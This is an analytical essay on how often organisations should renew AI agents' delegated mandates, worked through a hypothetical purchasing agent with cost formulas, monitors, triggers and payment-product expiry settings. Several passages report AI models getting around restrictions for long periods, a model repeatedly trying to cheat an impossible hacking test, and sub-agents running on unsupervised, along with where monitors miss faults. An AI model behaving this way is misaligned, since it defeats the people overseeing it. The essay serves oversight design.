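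The most convincing argument for long intervals is that some work looks bad until it is finished. Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about a month after opening, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. A reviewer in May couldn't have known whether the business was failing or had only normal startup costs, as the people running the experiment hoped. By November the answer was clearer. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

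An owner who judged the café on profit alone would have had good reason to wait, but a renewal in May could have covered other things. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee thought Mona was forgetting old orders once they dropped out of its working memory. The owner could have fixed that with a list of past orders and left the verdict on profit until autumn. Similarly, if the purchasing agent is halfway through moving to a new supplier, the manager can wait for the first deliveries before judging the move. She can still decide now whether the firm wants a new supplier at all, and whether the agent should be able to sign a three-year contract.

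## Whether monitoring between renewals justifies a longer interval

An agent that loses track of its spending limit an hour after a renewal can overspend for days before a manager looks again. Software that checks every order could stop the first one over the limit. If a monitor runs continuously and alerts the principal when something goes wrong, renewal dates may seem to add little except more chances to approve without thinking.

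The US government accepted part of this argument for its own computer systems. Agencies used to reauthorise each system every three years. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to replacing that rule with continuous assessment, according to GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule*. As quoted in Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, NIST's current guidance, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), replaces the end date with a set "time-driven authorization frequency", at which an official reviews each system and decides whether the risk is still acceptable.

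So agencies stopped setting an expiry date for authorisations but still review systems on a schedule. Federal News Network's *NIST tells agencies how to get ready for continuous monitoring* lists events that also trigger an early review, including a new mission, a new authorising official and a significant change to the system. Without an end date, though, a system can keep running after a missed review, just as national emergencies continued after theirs were missed.

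### Events that bring a mandate back early

A spending limit is the simplest trigger. Software adds up the orders and stops the agent at $300,000, so nobody has to judge whether any order was sensible. But the limit only catches faults that raise spending, so it would have missed the bathroom firm's lowest-price rule, which cut the firm's bills.

Whether an anomaly trigger detects a gradual change depends on what it treats as usual behaviour. Suppose the purchasing agent moves two percentage points of its orders to the distant supplier every week, and the monitor raises an alarm if a supplier's share differs by more than ten points from its average over the previous four weeks. The gap stays at five points, so the alarm never goes off, even after half the business has moved. If the monitor compares each week with the start of the mandate instead, the alarm goes off in week six.

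Circumstances can also change while the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose owners tested it under particular market conditions. If a severe disruption ends those conditions, the proposed system could lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval. The bathroom firm could similarly write down the exchange rates and delivery times that its mandate assumes. Shajari acknowledges that writing down a requirement protects nobody if software can't reliably observe whether it is met, and has tested the system only on simulated trading.

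A trigger also has to apply to actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. In another of Shajari's examples, the system approves and queues a trade, then cuts the agent's limit before the trade goes out. Software that treats the queued trade as approved will still send it, so the system checks again at execution.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic. A single block means little, since about 10% of sessions at one company using the classifier contain at least one. A run of blocks suggests that the agent can't do its job within its limits, and the job itself may be the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert. For a long mandate,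 a run of blocks should therefore lead to a renewal decision, because approving the next few actions one at a time won't fix an impossible goal.

All these triggers produce false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the purchasing agent's 2,080 orders a year, the manager gets about 21 false alarms a year. If the agent has one fault every 100 days, she gets at most four real ones. She may start dismissing alarms as readily as users approve permission prompts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the reviewer what influenced the proposed action and offering choices besides yes and no, such as narrowing the agent's powers.

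### OpenAI's pause and its monitor for whole runs

In July 2026 OpenAI reported on its staff's use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. The company's existing tests had not revealed this. Because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, OpenAI noticed the behaviour and paused access.

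During the pause, the company turned the incidents into new tests and retrained the model. It had found its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. The company also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

The main new safeguard was a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops, instead of each action alone, for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

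OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is good evidence that monitoring can catch misbehaviour that happens too quickly for scheduled renewals. In the incident that led to the withdrawn publication, the model spent about an hour getting past a restriction, and no practical renewal schedule is that frequent. It is weaker evidence about how much a monitor misses. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and it tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had prompted it to build them. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the recreated situations, which could make the safeguards look better than they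 are.

The pause was close to a triggered renewal, because OpenAI withdrew the model's access, reconsidered whether and how it should continue, and restored access on new terms. The monitor for whole runs supports a narrower decision, in which a user reviews one session and decides whether to let it continue.

### A trust score that suspends a session

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes combining a time limit with triggers for earlier renewal. The user signs a receipt that sets out what the agent may do, for how long and under which instructions, and software checks every action against it. The software keeps a trust score for the session, which starts at 100. Each anomaly, such as a repeated pattern of blocked actions, lowers the score by up to one point, and each clean action restores 0.01. Below 30, the software judges actions more strictly.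 Below 10, it blocks everything until the user reauthorises the session.

An agent under an attacker's control could hide its misconduct among ordinary actions. Detected hostile instructions lower the first counter by 0.8 points, and 80 clean actions restore them. Nelson therefore adds a second counter that never recovers. It also starts at 100, and it loses the same amount for each anomaly plus 3.6 points an hour even if nothing goes wrong. When it reaches 10, the session closes permanently and the user has to sign a new receipt.

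On the default settings, the second counter makes the trust score almost irrelevant. Because trust can recover and the counter can't, trust never reaches its limit first. An agent with a perfect record uses up the counter in 25 hours, the longest a session may last. The software would have to detect hostile instructions 108 times to close a session within an hour, so in practice elapsed time would end nearly every session. Nelson leaves the settings adjustable, so a firm can raise the penalties to make falling trust matter more.

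A purchasing mandate renewed every 25 hours would need about 350 signatures a year, and Nelson warns that a stream of small requests can lead people to approve them reflexively.

The design is only a proposal. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that people submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Nelson describes it as "an individual submission" in *Individual Submission*, an email to one of the Task Force's groups. The version of 13 June 2026 expires on 15 December. Nelson's company, Authproof, has an early prototype that passes 1,305 software tests, but there is no evidence yet on whether a falling trust score predicts harm.

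### Orders that match their instructions

Monitors of this kind compare the agent's actions with its instructions. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* quotes the documentation for Claude Code's classifier, which "decides whether the action matches what you asked for". Every order under the lowest-price rule matches what the bathroom firm asked for, so although the classifier stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands, there is no reason to expect it to stop any of these orders. OpenAI's monitor would probably pass them too, because the agent isn't getting around any limit.

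Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions left out harm that users had explicitly asked for, so it isn't evidence about mistaken instructions either. Nelson concedes a similar gap in the receipts. For example, a user who lets an agent write to a calendar may not want it to delete every event there.

A monitor could do better if it compared the agent's work with more than the mandate. The firm could track delivery times and complaints from the warehouse, or use a capable model to look for results that the managers might regret. That model might flag the nearby supplier's falling orders to the managers. This is worth doing, and it should become more useful as models improve. But managers who left delivery out of the mandate may well leave it off the list of things to track. A model that infers what they want doesn't depend on that list, but it can't know that the sales director has just decided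 to offer next-day fitting. Even when it infers correctly, someone with authority still has to renew the mandate by deciding what the firm wants.

Monitors also miss faults in how an agent carries out a sound instruction. Wang and colleagues tested one that intervenes when a coding agent's actions match a known pattern of failure. The agent failed 152 of 300 tasks, and the monitor never intervened in 35 of those. In those 35, the agent had usually reasoned badly, for instance by repairing the wrong part of the program, and its actions matched no known pattern. A model that reads the agent's reasoning can catch some of these errors, which is why Wang and colleagues use one to set their inspection schedule. But AISI treats its monitor's count of cheating attempts as a minimum, even after several rounds of improvement.

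A monitor that works today may also work less well on the next agent. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could degrade as AI advances. A firm that lengthened its renewal interval because of a monitor should retest the monitor whenever it changes the agent's model.

### When nobody is there to answer

Monitoring is a poor way to discover that a manager has left. If the agent keeps working normally, no trigger goes off, so nobody tries to reach her until the next renewal is due.

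The firm could add a trigger for this, as NIST did by listing a change of authorising official. A link to the personnel records would catch a resignation, but not a manager who has moved to another project and forgotten the agent, or one who still has the right job title but no longer reads the alerts.

Nelson's draft includes an optional check for changes in the signer's roles. By default, a change only produces a request for reauthorisation, and the agent carries on in the meantime. The draft also warns that a receipt can remain valid after the signer's employer suspends her account, and recommends short-lived receipts where that could happen.

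*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that most systems for delegating authority assume a human is present when the agent acts. For absent owners, it proposes a long-lived authorisation that software uses to issue short-lived permission for each round of work under the latest rules. As with website certificates, though, software can keep issuing these permissions for an owner who stopped caring about the task a year ago, unless the long-lived authorisation also expires. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in commercial use and found that a user's consent can remain usable after the situation that justified it has changed. Matching consent more closely to the situation reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

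If a trigger goes off and the monitor pauses the purchasing agent, the agent should stay paused if nobody replies. The pause must also apply to any sub-agents it has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running, unsupervised, after somebody terminates the agent that launched them. Credentials that expire would stop the sub-agents even if the pause didn't.

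### How much longer the interval can be

The square-root rule gives an estimate of what monitoring is worth. Let *a* be the share of harm that comes from faults the monitor is able to recognise, and *m* the chance that it catches such a fault at once. Renewals then only have to deal with the rest, so the best interval becomes

τ = √(2c / (λh(1 − am))).

With the bathroom firm's earlier figures, the best interval without a monitor is 10 days. The next table shows how far a monitor extends it, using 89% as an optimistic value for *m*:

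| Share of harm the monitor can recognise | Best interval, 89% caught | Best interval, all caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 days | 12 days |
| 50% | 13 days | 14 days |
| 90% | 22 days | 32 days |
| 100% | 30 days | No limit |

If the monitor can recognise every kind of fault, the firm can renew a third as often. If half the harm comes from mistaken or outdated instructions, even a perfect monitor extends the interval by only four days. In that case, improving the monitor from 89% to 100% adds less than one day, so the firm would gain more by improving its renewals.

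Monitoring justifies the extra time mainly for faults in the agent's conduct, such as oversized orders, forgotten limits, attempts to get around restrictions and instructions planted by a fraudster. For these faults, a trigger can also replace the undo-window rule. If the monitor flags an order for 500 taps on the day the agent places it, the manager can cancel it within the return period regardless of when the next renewal falls. Monitoring helps much less when the agent has the wrong goal, and it does not justify extending the 13-week outer limit, which exists partly to detect an absent manager.

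The firm can estimate the product *am* from its own records. If the monitor caught six faults last year and renewals found six more of similar cost, *am* is about 0.5 and the interval can grow by about 40%. This is an upper estimate, because the records leave out faults that both missed. A year without alarms is no evidence about faults that the monitor can't recognise. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) adds that an agent's good record often comes from the same session that would gain more authority from it. The firm should therefore count faults from sources that the agent can't edit, such as supplier invoices and the warehouse's delivery log.

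## One mandate under all four rules

The bathroom firm has to write a renewal date into the purchasing mandate no matter how good its monitor is, and each of the four rules gives a different date. The comparison assumes that suppliers accept returns for 30 days and that the firm can cancel any contract within the same period. It also assumes that the firm has added a weekly risk tier for agents that can make permanent commitments on its behalf, so the monthly tier is now the middle one. The agent places its usual 40 orders a week, worth $20,000.

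| Rule | Interval | What it depends on | Renewals and harm, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | 13 weeks (about 90 days) | The loss the firm could survive if only the date worked | $276 |
| Risk tier | 30 days | The powers in the mandate | $100 |
| Cost | 10 days | The price of a renewal, and how often faults arise and what they cost | $60 |
| Undo window | At most 12 days | The return period, and the time to detect, decide and reverse | $61 at 12 days |

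The last column uses the earlier figures of $300 per renewal, one fault every 100 days and $600 of harm a day, on the assumption that every renewal catches every fault.

### Why the answers differ

The calendar rule uses almost no information about this agent. The firm chose 13 weeks because it could survive losing a quarter's orders, and the stationery agent gets the same date. The risk tier shortens the interval to 30 days, but it assumes that the firm can tell which powers are dangerous and that managers have limited time for renewals. The firm got monthly renewal by dividing 120 decisions a year among 30 agents. With only five agents, each could be renewed every 15 days, although the purchasing agent would be no more dangerous than before.

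The 30-day and 10-day intervals differ because the tier leaves out the cost of harm. Monthly renewal would be the cheapest choice if a fault cost $67 a day instead of $600, if a renewal cost $2,700 instead of $300, or if faults arose every 900 days instead of every 100. Otherwise, the monthly tier costs the firm $40 a day more than renewing every 10 days, or about $14,600 a year.

The cost rule and the undo-window rule nearly agree by coincidence. If suppliers doubled their return period to 60 days, the undo-window rule would allow 42 days, while the cost rule would still give 10. If a renewal cost $1,200, the cost rule would give 20 days, but the undo-window rule would allow only 12. The firm would then renew every 12 days to keep its right to return goods, and pay $16 a day more than if it renewed every 20.

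### When the manager misses things

With a catch probability of *d*, the daily cost of renewing every τ days is

300/τ + 6τ(1/d − 1/2),

where 6 is the fault rate multiplied by the daily harm (0.01 × 600). At ten days with a 60% catch probability, renewals cost 300/10 = $30 a day and faults cost 60 × (1.67 − 0.5) = $70. The next table does the same sum for the other invented catch probabilities. The last two rows assume that the manager never does better than 80%.

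| Interval | Catch probability | Renewals, per day | Faults, per day | Total, per day | Bad orders found in time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | $300 | $117 | $417 | 46% |
| 5 days | 40% | $60 | $60 | $120 | 70% |
| 10 days | 60% | $30 | $70 | $100 | 65% |
| 20 days | 80% | $15 | $90 | $105 | 48% |
| 30 days | 80% | $10 | $135 | $145 | 32% |
| 13 weeks | 80% | $3 | $410 | $413 | 11% |

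Daily and quarterly renewal have almost the same total cost. The daily manager spends $300 a day on renewals that catch very little, while the quarterly manager spends $3 a day but loses money to faults that run for months.

Ten-day and 20-day intervals differ in cost by only $5 a day. Raz, who modelled error-prone inspections, also found that cost changes little when the interval is somewhat longer or shorter than the best one. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer ten days.

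The last column gives a better reason. The warehouse counts a wrong order on day 12, and the manager has to find the mistake by day 24 to leave time for deciding and returning. With ten-day renewals, those 12 days contain one renewal for most orders and two for the rest. Suppose the agent orders 500 taps just after a renewal. The manager could catch the mistake at the renewal on day 20, but she has a 40% chance of missing it. If she does, the firm can no longer return the taps, because the next renewal falls on day 30, when the return period ends, and she and the warehouse still need six days. The average life of a fault on this schedule, 11.7 days, does not show this risk.

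Renewing every five days instead of ten would let the firm return about five more of every 100 bad orders, for an extra $20 a day. With one fault every 100 days, each additional return would cost roughly $40,000. The average order is worth $500, so the firm should keep renewing every ten days.

### Three changes to the facts

The next table shows what each rule gives if one fact changes and the rest stay the same.

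| Rule | Contracts become impossible to cancel | The agent orders 500 taps instead of 50 | The manager takes three weeks' leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | 13 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks; usually no renewal due |
| Risk tier | 7 days | 30 days, or 14 if the interval depends on the agent's record | 30 days; probably one due |
| Cost | About 7 days | Renew now, then about every 9 days | 10 days; two or three due |
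| Undo window | No interval is short enough | At most 12 days, plus a deadline for returning the taps | At most 12 days; one or two due |

Permanent contracts move the mandate into the weekly tier. The cost rule gives a similar answer if a mistaken mandate leads to, say, one bad contract a month that costs $18,000. That adds $600 a day to the harm and shortens the renewal interval from 10 days to 7. But no renewal can undo a contract the agent has already signed, so under the undo-window rule the firm still has to approve each one.

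The 500 taps barely affect the long-run interval, but they make a much stronger case for an immediate renewal. If the firm had counted five faults in 500 days and now counts six, the interval under the cost rule shortens from 10 days to about 9. On the earlier figures, an incident raises the chance that the mandate itself is mistaken from 6% to 27%, which makes the expected harm about $160 a day. If the next renewal is a week away and the manager catches 60% of faults, renewing today saves about $680 on average and costs $300.

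She also has to decide what to do with the taps, which is a separate question from whether the instructions were clear. Microsoft makes a similar distinction for AI agents that have their own accounts in Entra, its system for controlling access to files and programs. A human *sponsor* answers for each agent. After a security incident, the sponsor may judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected, and can authorise suspending the agent or changing its permissions.

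None of the four rules depends on whether anyone is available to renew, so the intervals stay the same when the manager goes on leave. The shorter the interval, the more renewals she misses. Suppose she renews on the day she leaves and next renews when she returns three weeks later, instead of after the usual 12 days. The orders most at risk are the roughly 50 that the agent placed between 3 and 12 days before she left. Those goods arrive after she has gone, and the last safe day to find a mistake passes before she is back. Letting the mandate lapse on day 12 would stop new orders but wouldn't help with these.

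The firm needs a deputy. In Entra, Microsoft lets a group act as sponsor, which gives every member the sponsor's rights. If a sponsor leaves the organisation, Microsoft automatically transfers the role to that person's manager, but this wouldn't help during a holiday. A deputy who has never dealt with the suppliers may catch fewer faults than the manager would.

### What splitting costs

The case of permanent contracts suggests splitting the mandate, so that one dangerous power doesn't force weekly renewal of everything else. Routine orders, changes of supplier and contracts could each have a separate mandate with its own renewal interval.

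Under the square-root rule, renewals and harm together cost √(2cλh) a day at the best interval, which is $60 for the whole mandate. If the firm splits the mandate into *n* equal parts and each part takes as long to review as the whole did, the total rises by a factor of √n, so three parts would cost $104 a day. The total stays at $60 only if each review costs a third as much, which is unlikely when every renewal needs its own meeting and figures.

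Splitting the mandate works better when its parts differ. Suppose changes of supplier cause five-sixths of the expected harm but take little time to read, so λh is 5 for them and 1 for routine orders. Each review has a fixed cost of $100, and reading time brings the total to $150 for supplier changes and $250 for orders. The best intervals are then 7.7 days and 22 days, at a combined cost of $61 a day. The firm makes 63 decisions a year instead of 37 and saves nothing. A 22-day interval is also too long to catch a bad order in time to return it. If the firm renews the ordering mandate every 12 days instead, it makes nearly 80 decisions a year at $66 a day.

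Splitting the mandate can also hide its most serious fault. Under the lowest-price rule, one manager would see cheap orders, another a supplier with falling sales, and a third a three-year contract at a good discount. Each might renew their part because it looks sensible. Someone who reviewed all three parts together would be more likely to notice that the firm was about to lose its nearby supplier.

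So the firm should separate only the powers that renewal can't control. Contract signing is one such power, because the firm needs to approve each contract anyway. Routine orders and supplier changes are better kept in one mandate.

### Fitting the clocks together

Each rule can then supply one part of the schedule:

| Clock | Setting |
|---|---|
| First renewal | Day 3 |
| Later renewals | Every 10 days or $43,000 of orders, whichever comes first |
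| Contracts | Approval of each one |
| Outer limit | Somebody rewrites the whole mandate every 13 weeks |

The early first renewal is meant to catch mistakes in the original instructions, such as a spending limit with an extra zero. The ten-day interval comes from the cost table and leaves two days to spare under the undo-window rule.

The spending limit is for the busy season, when the agent places three times as many orders. If faults then arise three times as often and do three times the daily harm, the invented catch probabilities give a daily cost of $600 with five-day renewals, $660 with ten-day renewals and $825 with 20-day renewals. The limit is therefore $43,000, which is five days' spending at the busy-season rate. The earlier limit of $29,000 was based on a manager who catches every fault. In the busy season it would trigger a renewal every 3.4 days, and at that interval she would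 probably catch fewer than 40% of faults. Outside the busy season, the mandate comes up for renewal after ten days, before the agent reaches the spending limit.

At the other renewals somebody decides whether to continue the mandate, but at the outer limit of 13 weeks somebody writes it again. Research on maintenance supports this when reviews are unreliable. The classic result is that replacing a working part is a waste if the part doesn't age. Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante, in *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, show that replacing such a part can be worthwhile when inspections miss failures, because a replacement restores the system and an inspection may not. In one of their examples, inspections miss nine failures in ten, and the cheapest policy is to replace the part at the first inspection whatever it finds. He, Maillart and Prokopyev (2015),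 in *Scheduling Preventive Maintenance as a Function of an Imperfect Inspection Interval*, study a schedule with the same structure as the firm's, in which unreliable inspections happen at a regular interval and the system is fully renewed after a set number of them.

The benefit to the firm comes from catching faults that the manager can't see. Suppose one fault in ten is like this. In a one-year mandate, each runs for half a year on average, and together they cost $109 a day. If someone who can see them rewrites the mandate every 13 weeks, the cost falls to $27 a day. Each rewrite is therefore worth up to about $7,500, far more than an ordinary renewal costs. The rewrite has to start from what the firm now wants. If the manager copies the old text and changes the date, the lowest-price rule stays in force. New text can also contain new mistakes, so the firm should restart the short first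 interval after each rewrite. Berrade and colleagues consider a parallel case, in which an inspector wrongly condemns a strong part and a weak one takes its place.

The firm makes about 40 renewal decisions a year in total at the usual pace. At $300 each, they cost $12,000, or just over 1% of what the agent spends. The rewrites take longer than this estimate allows for, and it doesn't include contract approvals.

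### Expiry settings in current products

Claude Code can repeat a task on a schedule, such as checking every ten minutes whether a software build has finished. According to Anthropic, these recurring tasks expire seven days after the user creates them, which limits how long a forgotten one can run. *Claude Code Deep Dive* (the-gigi, 2026) describes a three-day limit in March 2026. A user who wants more time has to cancel the task and create it again, or move it to a longer-lasting scheduling option.

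The seven-day limit is based only on time, so a task that runs every minute could run about 10,000 times before it expires, while a daily task would run seven times. The task also runs once more as it expires. That is harmless when the task is checking on software, but a purchasing agent built the same way would place one more order just as its authority ended.

Payment systems come closer to the firm's combination of clocks. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body, lets a user sign an "open" mandate and leave the agent to buy within its terms. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the terms a user can set, including a total budget, a date range, how often the agent may pay and a maximum number of payments. Its sample open mandate lasts one hour.

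AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. That works well for buying a pair of shoes. But the task of keeping a warehouse supplied never ends, so the recommendation doesn't limit the purchasing mandate to less than its full year. A single signature could cover that year, because the expiry field is optional and one of the sample terms allows 12 monthly payments.

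Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft standard that lists automated replenishment among its uses, gives firmer numbers. The user's credential lasts about a year, the instructions to an agent that buys on its own last between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's signature on a particular purchase lasts about five minutes. A ten-day renewal interval falls within the limits for instructions, but a quarterly one is too long. Even at the 30-day maximum, a firm would have to sign 13 times a year.

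Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a narrower tool, a payment token that works with one seller up to a maximum amount. The example in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* expires after 24 hours. The agent sets the maximum to match the purchase, which limits what a thief or a dishonest seller could take but not how many tokens the agent creates. Somebody has to keep a running total to limit that. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a shopper who allows an agent $300 a month for groceries. A fourth purchase can exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for payment cards, has drafted a shared service for tracking such instructions.

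Of these products, Entra comes closest to the kind of renewal the firm needs. According to Microsoft, an administrator chooses how long an agent's access lasts, and the system warns the sponsor before it ends. The sponsor can ask for an extension, which can require approval from other people. If the sponsor does nothing, access ends. The firm could set the period to ten days and name a group as the sponsor to cover holidays. But the approvers decide whether the agent should keep its access, and they could agree to that without seeing the lowest-price rule. Sponsors supply a business justification with each request, so the firm could require them to include the agent's current instructions and what the firm now wants from its suppliers.
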